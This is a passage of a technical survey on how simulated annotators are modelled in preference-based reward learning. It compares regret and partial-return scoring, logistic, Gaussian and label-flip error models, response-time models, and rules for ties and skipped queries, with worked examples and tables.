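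A person has no such table of values and may not know what the best behaviour is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that assuming annotators know this is less reasonable when they lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were hard to find, and regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return did. A rough sense of good and bad positions may be enough in a game like this, but perhaps not in a task where even experts disagree about the best move.

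Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, raise the same objection and propose a score that asks less of the annotator. A person watching a robot only has to guess how well it will do if it carries on under its current policy. The score adds this guess to the reward in the clip:

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{H-1}\, \hat Q(s_H, a_H).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\hat Q$ is the watched policy's expected return from the last state and action onwards, plus a bounded error for the person's misjudgement. The formula gives a higher score to a robot moving towards a goal than to one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. The two vans also get different scores. If the watched policy needs three moves for every step of progress, and we ignore discounting and misjudgement, their $\hat Q$ values are −9 and −21, and their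 scores are −11 and −23.

Unlike regret, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip scores higher for starting in a good position. For example, suppose one van starts three moves from its destination, wastes two moves and ends up where it began, while a second starts ten moves away and drives two moves straight towards its destination. If the watched policy usually drives straight, the scores are −5 and −10, so the first van ranks higher despite wasting its moves. Their regrets are 2 and 0, so the second van ranks higher by regret. The starting value cancels when both clips begin in the same state, but Assmus and colleagues designed their method for clips that begin in different states.

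The score also changes as the agent improves, so an annotator may answer the same query differently later in training. Assmus and colleagues collect new labels each time they update the policy that produces the clips. A learner that keeps every label in one database, as Christiano and colleagues' does, would mix answers based on different expectations of the future.

A longer clip's score depends less on the annotator's foresight, because the factor $\gamma^{H-1}$ shrinks the guess about the future and any error in it. Longer clips also take more effort to compare, and Assmus and colleagues found that their agents learned less well when clips were too long or too short.

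### Choices in recent studies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. They ask for comparisons of whole trajectories to reduce the harm from a wrong model of how people judge short clips, and they draw their simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model.

The definition of regret explains why this helps. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, their starting values cancel and no future reward remains. Unless chance plays a part, the difference in regret then equals the difference in summed reward, so both annotators give the same answers. But full episodes take effort to watch. Assmus and colleagues point out that nobody can easily compare hours of driving, and that several short comparisons provide more information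 than one long one of the same total length.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, keep short clips and use both formulas. They simulate a crowd of users who have different goals but share a strong aversion to unsafe states. They define one annotator that scores clips by partial return and another that uses regret, each with a rationality coefficient. They describe the usual method for partial return, which is to fit a reward model and then train a policy, while for regret they use a method that learns the policy directly from the labels.

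A learner can also treat regret labels as if they came from summed rewards. According to Lin and Brown, who cite later work by Knox's group, the learned reward then approximates each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. Maximising this reward still leads to the best policy, so the learner can behave well even if its reward appears wrong when compared with the hidden one.

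### Changing how people answer

All these formulas are meant to fit the annotator to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the reverse in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and changed how people answer. They taught every participant the reward function of a grid game like the delivery task, then used three kinds of intervention.

The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret on screen while people compared them, without telling people to use it. The second trained people to calculate one of these scores and gave them practice pairs with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

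The team repeated the training experiment but switched to a new space-themed game before the comparisons. It also repeated the question experiment in a game with tunnels that move the van to a random place. In that game, one group saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to elicit preferences based on a third score, the change in expected return. This score is the first regret formula with its sign reversed, so it includes luck.

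The table gives the percentage of answers that matched an error-free version of the target formula.

| Intervention | People (intervention / control) | Target formula | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Score on screen | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
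| Training, then a new game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Question, with tunnels | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Question, with tunnels | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 |

In all four experiments without tunnels, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier study, though the research groups overlap and the games are similar. Because the control group already favoured regret, training or a new question had less room to push people towards it. People who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 for partial return.

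Changing the question annotators are asked matters most in practice, because it takes no extra effort and does not require a known reward function. It moved people significantly towards partial return but not towards regret. In the tunnel game, the question aimed at the change in expected return had its only significant effect on the fit to regret. A designer can't assume that a sensible wording will have the intended effect, but the partial-return result suggests that a simulated annotator's scoring rule should match the question real annotators will see.

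The samples were small, and many participants were excluded. In the question experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing checks of understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The significance tests also treated all answers as independent, although each person gave about fifty, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

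Compared with the control group, people trained on partial return gave answers that fit the formula better, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial-return labels leave out.

The training groups also saw a different question from the control group during the main comparisons. They were asked directly which path had the higher value of the score they had learned, so part of the effect may come from following an instruction. Even so, about a quarter of their answers in the original game disagreed with the error-free formula.

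## How random error is added to the answers

Even people who had just practised a scoring rule broke it in about a quarter of their answers. A simulated annotator would otherwise follow its rule every time, so experimenters often add random error. Some formulas make errors more likely when two clips have similar scores, while others make errors equally likely on every pair. The choice of formula affects what a learner can infer from the labels, even when the total number of errors is the same.

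### Logistic choice

The most common error model is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality coefficient β:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The program draws a new random answer with this probability every time, so a repeated query may get a different answer.

In the running example, clip B is better by 0.1. An annotator with β = 1 picks B 52.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This rises to 73 per cent with β = 10 and to above 99.9 per cent with β = 100.

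The formula reflects the idea that people rarely confuse clearly different options but often contradict themselves on similar ones. Each additional unit of reward gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^\beta$. With β = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at a gap of 1 and 20 to 1 (about a 95 per cent chance) at a gap of 3.

### Noise on each score

Another method adds the error to the scores before the annotator compares them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulates users of an assistive robot, such as an exoskeleton, who compare two of its settings. The program adds a separate normally distributed error, with standard deviation σ, to each setting's score and picks the setting with the higher total.

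The answer is wrong when the noise outweighs the reward gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Thurstone's 1927 proposal, that impressions of an item vary from one occasion to the next, has this form in its simplest version.

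Park and Collins use rewards between 0 and 1 and set σ to 0.02. The table compares their annotator's error rates with those of a logistic annotator whose β gives the same error rate at a gap of 0.02.

| Reward gap | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | Logistic choice, β = 57.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 0.04 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.23% | 0.98% |
| 0.16 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 10,000 |

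The logistic and Gaussian formulas give similar error rates on close pairs, but Gaussian noise makes errors on obvious pairs far rarer. Park and Collins chose σ to have this effect. Their learner still uses a logistic choice model and estimates β from the answers, so its model of the annotator differs slightly from the annotator itself.

The program must draw new noise for every comparison. If it drew the noise only once per clip, the annotator would misjudge that clip in the same way in every query. Its answers would then be consistent with a slightly different hidden reward, and repeating the questions would not expose the error.

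Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also reverse preference labels by adding noise to the underlying rewards. They simulate six kinds of feedback, including ratings and demonstrations, and wanted a consistent noise scheme for all of them. In this scheme, β sets the amount of noise, so a larger β means worse answers, but in their formula for the reward model, β is the usual rationality coefficient and a larger value means better answers.

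### Flipped answers

People also press the wrong key or look away at the wrong moment, which has little to do with how similar the clips are. A flip rate ε imitates such slips. The program first produces an answer by any of the rules above, then reverses it with probability ε. If the first step picks A with probability $P$, the final probability is

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P).$$

For a gap of 3 and β = 1, a flip rate of 0.1 reduces the chance of a correct answer from 95 to 86 per cent. At that flip rate, the chance cannot exceed 90 per cent, however large the gap is.

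The learner's formula in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method includes a 10 per cent chance of a random answer. This is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05, because half of random answers are correct by chance. At a gap of 3, the formula gives a 91 per cent probability of a correct answer. Metz and colleagues describe the method as switching preference labels with a probability of 10 per cent, which would double the flip rate and put the error in the labels instead of the formula.

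The next table gives the probability of a wrong answer under each error model.

| Reward gap | Logistic, β = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Flips only, ε = 0.1 | Logistic, β = 1, then flips, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 47.2% | 10% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 24.0% | 10% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 10% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.02% | 10% | 10.5% |

An annotator whose only errors are random flips is still right 90 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.1, where a person would probably be guessing. Combining flips with logistic choice gives a more plausible pattern, with many errors on close pairs and a few on obvious ones.

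### What a learner can infer from errors

When errors depend on the reward gap, we can estimate the gap from the error rate. Suppose a logistic annotator with β = 1 answers the same query 100 times. The gap is about $\ln(73/27)$, or 1.0, if it prefers A 73 times, and about 2.0 if it prefers A 88 times.

Collecting this information can take many labels. In the running example with β = 1, the learner would need about 1,600 answers to the same query before a preference of 52.5 per cent was two standard errors above 50 per cent. Learners rarely repeat a query that often. Instead, they combine answers about many different clips, which works because the same weights or network parameters determine all the scores.

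*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025) contrasts logistic errors with flips. It notes that flips affect easy and hard comparisons alike, which "injects labels that no reward function can explain". Suppose clip A is better than clip B, B is better than clip C, and an otherwise error-free annotator reverses 10 per cent of its answers. It then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C 90 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a preference of 90 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. The gap between A and C must then be 4.4, which predicts a preference of 98.8 per cent instead of 90, so no three rewards fit all three frequencies.

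The answers still preserve the order of the clips, because most answers stay correct as long as ε is below one half. Information about the size of the gaps is lost, and a plain Bradley–Terry learner has to fit a compromise between pairs that imply incompatible rewards.

A learner can limit the damage from flipped labels by allowing for them in its own formula. Suppose the reward model rates A better than B by 5, but a label favours B. Under the plain formula, the label has a loss of 5.0 and pushes the predicted gap down with a strength of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, the loss is 2.9 and the strength of the push is only 0.11. A single wrong label on an obvious pair therefore hardly changes the reward model. But correct labels also have little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

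### A fixed error probability for every query

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use an even simpler model in the learner, in which a person picks the better of two paths with the same probability $p$ in every query. This is equivalent to flipping an error-free annotator's answers with probability $1-p$. They write that a person may err because he or she cares about features missing from the model or is unsure because the paths are similar, but a constant $p$ does not account for similarity.

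Their learner compares many candidate weight lists and sets $p$ to 0.85. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.85 and that of every other candidate by 0.15, then rescales the results. One answer changes the odds between an agreeing and a disagreeing candidate by a factor of 5.7. Under logistic choice with β = 1, the factor would depend on the gaps the two candidates predict. It would be 1.1 for gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, and 20 for gaps of 3 and −3. The fixed probability therefore gives too much weight to answers on close comparisons and too little to answers on obvious ones.

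Wilde and colleagues tested this learner with a simulated user whose errors follow the logistic formula. On a driving task with four features, it found paths about as good as those of a competing method, and it did better on two tasks with more features. The methods chose different queries, so the results do not isolate the effect of the error model. The learner asked about paths that differed a lot in cost, and the simulated user answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the task. Close pairs, where a fixed probability misleads the learner most, were therefore probably uncommon. The test shows that a learner can succeed with a wrong error model if its queries are easy to answer.

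### Why β has no meaning without units

In the logistic formula, the probability of an error depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every gap by 100, so an annotator with β = 1 becomes as reliable as one with β = 100 was before. The same β can therefore describe a nearly error-free annotator in one task and a nearly random one in another.

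Wilde and colleagues, for example, used the same logistic formula in all three tasks, with no coefficient and with user weights of length 1. When the competing method chose the queries, the simulated user was right with an average probability of 0.84 in the driving task, which had four features, and 0.99 in a navigation task with 19 features. Part of this difference comes from the queries, since the method used random paths in the driving task and a few optimal paths in the navigation task.

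Benchmark rewards also differ in scale. Cao and colleagues use clips of 50 steps in most of their tasks. The reward can reach 1 per step in the walking task and 10 per step in the button-pressing task, so the maximum clip scores are 50 and 500. If two clips differ by 1 per cent of the maximum score, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better clip 62 per cent of the time in the walking task and 99 per cent of the time in the button-pressing task.

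Cao and colleagues tested robustness on the button task with either logistic errors at β = 1 or flip rates of 0.10 and 0.15. At β = 1, the error rate exceeds 1 per cent only when the two clips' scores differ by less than 4.6, which is under 1 per cent of the maximum score. Unless most of the clips had very similar scores, the logistic annotator probably made far fewer errors than the flipping one. The two conditions also used different learners and training lengths, so we can't tell from their success rates which kind of error is more harmful. Within the flip condition, where the baseline learner stayed the same, success fell from 16 to 2 per cent as the flip rate ε rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

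### Dividing by clip length

Clip length changes the reliability of the answers too, because the partial return adds up the rewards of all the steps. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, remove this effect by dividing each clip's return by its number of steps $H$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))/H}}.$$

They set β to 5, with clips of 10 steps in small grid worlds and 32 steps in other tasks. The table shows the effect for a pair in which A earns 0.1 more than B at every step.

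| Clip length | Gap in summed reward | A chosen, β = 1 on the sum | Gap in average reward | A chosen, β = 5 on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.0 | 73% | 0.1 | 62% |
| 32 steps | 3.2 | 96% | 0.1 | 62% |
| 50 steps | 5.0 | 99% | 0.1 | 62% |

Averaging works well for differences that persist throughout a clip, but it gives brief events less weight as clips get longer. If two clips differ only in that one contains a crash that loses 10 points, the annotator with β = 5 prefers the clip without the crash 99 per cent of the time when the clips are 10 steps long, and 83 per cent of the time when they are 32 steps long. A person would probably notice the crash at either length.

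Dividing by length also leaves the units of reward unchanged. Park and Collins rescale each simulated user's reward to run from 0 to 1 over a large sample of robot settings, so their σ of 0.02 is 2 per cent of that range, whatever the original units.

Even with a common scale, the share of wrong answers depends on which pairs the program asks about, so the share can change as the agent improves. An experimenter can calculate the average probability of a correct answer over the pairs actually asked about, as Wilde and colleagues do. This average is easier to compare across tasks than β or σ.

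Baur and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed β = 5 when the labels came from an annotator with β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, even an average gap of 1 per step gives the better clip only a 50.2 per cent chance, so the labels contained almost no information. The learner's policies did worse, but they would probably have done badly even if it had known the true β. A test with moderately noisy labels would better measure how much assuming the wrong coefficient hurts performance.

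### Annotators with response times

The formulas so far produce an answer but not a response time. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff proposed in 1978, to explain both. *Time will tell* (2018) describes how the same underlying values can produce different choices and response times in this model. The model applies to a pair of clips as follows.

1. A running total of evidence starts at zero.
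2. The total drifts towards the better clip at a speed equal to the reward gap, while random noise moves it up and down.
3. The annotator answers A if the total first reaches an upper barrier $b$, and B if it first reaches the lower barrier $-b$.
4. The response time is the time it takes to reach either barrier.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the choice probabilities and the average response time are

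$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2b\,(R(A)-R(B))}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{\text{gap}}\tanh(b \times \text{gap}).$$

The first formula is logistic choice with β = 2b, so ignoring response times gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes. The formula also suggests that β reflects caution, because a person who waits for more evidence has a higher barrier b and makes fewer errors. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) makes the same connection between sensitivity to reward and caution.

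| Reward gap | Better clip chosen, b = 0.5 | Average time, b = 0.5 | Better clip chosen, b = 1 | Average time, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.15 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

People answer faster when the gap is larger, so response time indicates how strong a preference is even when the choice is the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore uses response times as a signal of preference strength. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applied a similar idea to choices between earlier and later rewards, and found that including response times improved predictions and affected the estimated preferences.

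Response times can also help when labels come from people with different preferences. Suppose half of the annotators see a gap of 3 in favour of A and the other half see a gap of 1 in favour of B. The average gap is 1 in favour of A, but with β = 1 the group picks A 61 per cent of the time, so a learner that treats the group as one person would infer a gap of only 0.45. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each annotator a separate drift and uses choices and times to estimate the average. *Preference Learning with Response Time* assumes that everyone shares one reward function.

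When people compare video clips, their measured response time includes the time spent watching, and a slow answer may come from a distraction instead of a close comparison. Simulated drift-diffusion annotators don't have these problems unless the experimenter adds them, so a method tested only on simulated response times may do worse with people's.

### Fitting the error to human answers

Experimenters choose many of the noise settings in these simulations. Park and Collins picked σ to make close comparisons unreliable and obvious ones reliable, and Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find suitable values. An experimenter can also estimate β from human answers by choosing the value that makes those answers most probable, as Knox and colleagues did with their scaling factor.

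Estimating β and ε together requires comparisons with a wide range of gaps. At a gap of 3, an annotator with β = 1 and a flip rate ε of 0.1 is right 86 per cent of the time, and so is one with β = 0.61 and no flips. At a gap of 10, the first is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 99.8 per cent. Answers at large gaps therefore identify ε, and answers at smaller gaps identify β.

The fitted error also includes any error in the scoring rule. For example, the answers of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' control groups look noisier under partial return than under regret. If people consistently use a score that isn't in the formula, the fitted β will be too low and they will appear more random than they are.

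Asking a person the same question twice can help distinguish inconsistency from a wrong scoring rule. If the person errs independently with probability $e$ each time, the two answers agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 82 per cent when $e = 0.1$. This calculation doesn't require knowing the hidden reward, but people who remember their first answer will seem too consistent.

In one case from Cao and colleagues' study with five volunteers, most of them preferred the clip with the lower summed reward, even though the interface displayed both sums, because the robot's movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. This disagreement with the reward was clearly not random. Logistic choice with a positive β, or a flip rate below one half, always makes the higher-scoring clip more likely to be chosen, so neither can reproduce a majority for the lower-scoring clip.

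## Comparisons too close to call

The error models described so far always return a choice. People often decline to choose, and they have different reasons for it.

Suppose a passenger compares clips of self-driving cars. In the first pair, one car is faster and the other keeps a safer distance, and she likes them equally. In the second pair, the cars drive at 60 and 60.5 km/h, and she sees no difference, although she cares about speed. In the third pair, both cars are stuck in a ditch, and ranking them seems pointless. A simulated annotator needs a separate rule for each case, but papers often treat all three as the same.

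| Answer | Usual formula | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | hard tie threshold on the reward gap | the label (0.5, 0.5) |
| "I can't tell the difference" | soft tie parameter | a tie, which it can interpret with a tie probability |
| "Neither is worth judging" | skip threshold on the better clip's score | nothing |

Bıyık and colleagues measured two of these separately in a study where 15 people watched simulated driving and tossing and 12 watched a real robot arm. After each query, participants rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the clips apart. They still had to pick a clip every time, so the study recorded no ties.

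The two tie formulas match the answers only loosely, because both depend on the reward gap alone, and a small gap doesn't mean that two clips look alike. In the running example, the clips' scores differ by only 0.1, but speed and clearance each differ by half their range, which anyone would notice. A rule for whether clips look alike would have to compare the features themselves and return a tie when all the differences are small.

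The word "incomparable" causes more confusion. Lee and colleagues use it for pairs in which neither clip contains the desired behaviour, and their annotator skips such pairs. When they report their results, they say this annotator skips queries "with similar behaviors", but its rule does not check for similarity. Simulated annotators also have no pairs that are incomparable in the ordinary sense, such as a fast clip and a safe one that a person could not rank, because the hidden reward gives every clip a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

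### The hard threshold

The annotator of Lee and colleagues answers a query in four steps.

1. If both clips score below the skip threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the reward gap is smaller than the hard tie threshold $\tau$, it returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it picks a clip with the logistic formula, using the rationality coefficient and the recency weight.
4. It reverses this choice with a probability equal to the flip rate.

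Only the last two steps involve error. Suppose $\tau$ is 3 and the rationality coefficient is 1. The annotator always declares a tie at a gap of 2.9, but at 3.1 it never does, and it picks the better clip 96 per cent of the time. It therefore uses the exact gap to decide whether to choose, and then makes mistakes when choosing. A person's uncertainty would probably affect both decisions.

The tie rule also ignores the recency weight. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it runs, and it runs for the first 10 steps of one 50-step clip and the last 10 steps of another. Both clips have a partial return of 10, so any positive threshold makes them a tie. With a recency weight of 0.9, their scores would be 0.1 and 6.5, and an annotator who remembers mainly the end would strongly prefer the second clip. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so this did not affect their experiments, but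 it would affect an annotator that combines the settings.

With a threshold of zero, the annotator never declares a tie, because no gap is smaller than zero. It must still choose between clips with identical scores, and the error-free annotator of Lee and colleagues picks the second clip. Identical scores are rare when rewards vary continuously but common in video games, where the score may not change during either clip. If the program shows the clips in random order, the labels for these pairs are effectively random.

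A fixed threshold works best when rewards have a known scale. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use features that all run from 0 to 1. Their simulated users call two states equivalent when their rewards, or their values for the feature in question, differ by less than a threshold the team set by experiment. Even with this fixed feature scale, users with larger weights declare fewer ties. With a threshold of 0.06, for example, a reward gap of 0.05 is a tie, but a user with doubled weights sees a gap of 0.10 and has to choose.

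### A threshold that grows with the agent

Because benchmark rewards differ in scale, Lee and colleagues tie the threshold to the agent's current performance. If an episode has $T$ steps, a clip has $H$ steps and the current policy's average return is $\bar R$, then

$$\tau = \frac{H}{T} \times \bar R \times 0.1.$$

The first two factors give the score of an average clip, and the threshold is a tenth of that score. For example, with episodes of 1,000 steps, clips of 50 steps and an average return of 600, an average clip scores 30 and the threshold is 3. Clips that score 31 and 33 are a tie because they differ by only 2.

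| Average return | Average clip score | Threshold | Answer for clips scoring 31 and 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | second clip is better |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | second clip is better |
| 600 | 30 | 3 | equally good |
| 900 | 45 | 4.5 | equally good |

The answer for this pair changes once the average return passes 400, so a database of all past labels can contain contradictory answers for very similar pairs.

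The growing threshold also limits how much the labels can refine good behaviour. If the reward is at most 1 per step, a 50-step clip scores at most 50. At an average return of 900, any two clips scoring above 45.5 count as a tie, so the labels no longer distinguish a good walk from an excellent one. A clip in which the robot falls still loses clearly to one in which it walks.

Lee and colleagues chose this rule to make the annotator comparable across tasks, not because people's standards are known to rise in this way. The rule also requires positive returns. In a task that subtracts a point per move, the average return and the threshold are both negative, so the annotator never declares a tie.

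### Skipping a query

The skip rule looks at the better of the two clips:

$$\text{skip if } \max\big(R(A),\, R(B)\big) < \tau_{\text{skip}}.$$

Lee and colleagues set the skip threshold with the same adaptive formula. At an average return of 600, the threshold is 3, so the annotator skips a pair with scores of 1 and 2.5 but answers a pair with scores of 1 and 5.

When rewards can't be negative, two clips that both score below 3 also differ by less than 3. So if the tie threshold is also 3, every pair the annotator skips would otherwise have been labeled a tie. But a tie label pushes the reward model to score the two clips equally, while a skipped query has no effect on it.

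Skipping pairs of clips could remove useful information about poor behaviour, such as the difference between a robot that lies still and one that almost gets up. The adaptive threshold reduces this loss. When the average return is 20, the threshold is only 0.1, so the annotator still compares clips that score 1 and 2.5. It starts skipping them only after the agent has improved a lot.

Negative rewards cause a worse problem for the skip rule than for ties. In the delivery example, two clips with two moves each both score −2. A skip threshold of zero is supposed to turn the rule off, but −2 is below zero, so the rule as written would skip every such query. An experimenter with such a task has to disable the rule explicitly or shift the rewards.

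### Soft ties

In a soft tie model, the same uncertain impression determines both whether the annotator chooses and which option they choose. Bıyık and colleagues take their model from Krishnan (1977) and call its parameter $\delta$ the minimum perceivable difference. We can derive the model in three steps. Let $\Delta = R(A) - R(B)$ be the signed reward gap.

1. The annotator perceives $\Delta$ plus a random error from the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry model.
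2. If the perceived gap exceeds $\delta$, the annotator picks A. If it is below $-\delta$, the annotator picks B.
3. If it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the annotator answers "about equal".

The chances of picking each clip are then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}}.$$

Both are Bradley–Terry probabilities, except that each clip has to win by an extra margin of $\delta$. The tie gets whatever probability is left. To find it, write $a = e^{\delta-\Delta}$ and $b = e^{\delta+\Delta}$, so that $ab = e^{2\delta}$:

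$$1 - \frac{1}{1+a} - \frac{1}{1+b} = \frac{ab-1}{(1+a)(1+b)} = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

The right-hand side is the tie probability that Bıyık and colleagues use, so the three probabilities add up to one. At $\delta = 0$, the tie probability is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Rao and Kupper had already published this model in 1967. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they argued that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" because their perception is not sharp enough. Rao and Kupper's version uses strengths $\lambda_A = e^{R(A)}$ and $\lambda_B = e^{R(B)}$ and a parameter $\theta$ of at least 1:

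$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \theta\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\theta\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\theta\lambda_A)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $\lambda_A$ gives $1/(1+\theta e^{-\Delta})$, which is the formula above with $\theta = e^\delta$. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies the same model outside machine learning, to judges who compare city wards by their level of honour-based abuse and cannot always tell two wards apart.

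Bıyık and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1 in their simulations. At a gap of 1, the annotator picks the better clip 50 per cent of the time, picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time, and declares a tie 38 per cent of the time. Without a tie option, it would pick the worse clip 27 per cent of the time, so ties replace many of the errors, along with some correct answers.

In the running example, where the gap is 0.1, the tie probability is 46 per cent, the same as for two clips with identical scores. The simulated annotator would therefore name a winner more than half the time even if the program showed it the same clip twice. A person would surely notice that the clips were the same, and a hard threshold handles this case better.

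The soft and hard models are closely related, however. If we multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient $\beta$ and set $\delta = \beta\tau$, then $\tau$ is the threshold in units of reward and $\beta$ controls how sharp it is. With $\tau = 3$ and a gap of 2, the annotator declares a tie 72 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the soft model becomes an error-free annotator with a hard threshold.

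### Davidson's alternative

Davidson proposed a different model in 1970 to preserve the choice axiom, which Luce had stated in 1959. For pairs, the axiom requires the ratio of the two choice probabilities to equal the ratio of the strengths, $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. Rao and Kupper's model violates it. At a gap of 1, the ratio of the strengths is 2.7, but the annotator picks the better clip 4.2 times as often as the worse one.

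Davidson added a requirement that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities. With a tie parameter $\nu$, this gives

$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}.$$

The table compares the models with $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.86$, which give the same number of ties when the clips are equally good. The last two columns leave out ties and show how often the remaining answers are correct.

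| Reward gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Correct choices, Rao–Kupper | Correct choices, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 46% | 46% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 38% | 43% | 81% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

In Davidson's model, offering a tie option does not make the other answers more reliable, because the share of them that are correct is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. In Rao and Kupper's model, the other answers become more reliable because the annotator picks a clip only when the perceived gap is large. This seems more plausible for people who say "about equal" when they are unsure. Davidson's annotator also declares a tie 12 per cent of the time at a gap of 5, where a Bradley–Terry annotator would pick the worse clip less than 1 per cent of the time.

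Chen and colleagues chose the parameters of both models so that equally good options tie half the time, which requires $\theta = 3$ (or $\delta = 1.1$) and $\nu = 1$. This is close to Bıyık and colleagues' setting, but both groups chose the value instead of fitting it to people's answers.

A person's tie parameter may be unknown. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with $\delta$ between 0 and 2. Given two equally good clips, a user with $\delta = 0$ never declares a tie, and a user with $\delta = 2$ does so 76 per cent of the time. The learner estimated $\delta$ together with the reward weights, assuming only that $\delta$ was not negative. It learned more slowly than a learner that was given each user's $\delta$, but faster than one that offered no tie option. All the users followed the formula exactly, so this result does not show how well the method works for people who use the tie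 option inconsistently.

### What a tie can tell the learner

A tie between two clips that look different can be more informative than a choice. Suppose the passenger in the running example has a hard threshold of 0.15 and rates the fast and cautious clips as equally good. The reward gap is half the difference between her two weights, so the weights must differ by less than 0.3. About 14 per cent of weight lists of length 1 satisfy this, whereas a choice of either clip would have left 43 per cent.

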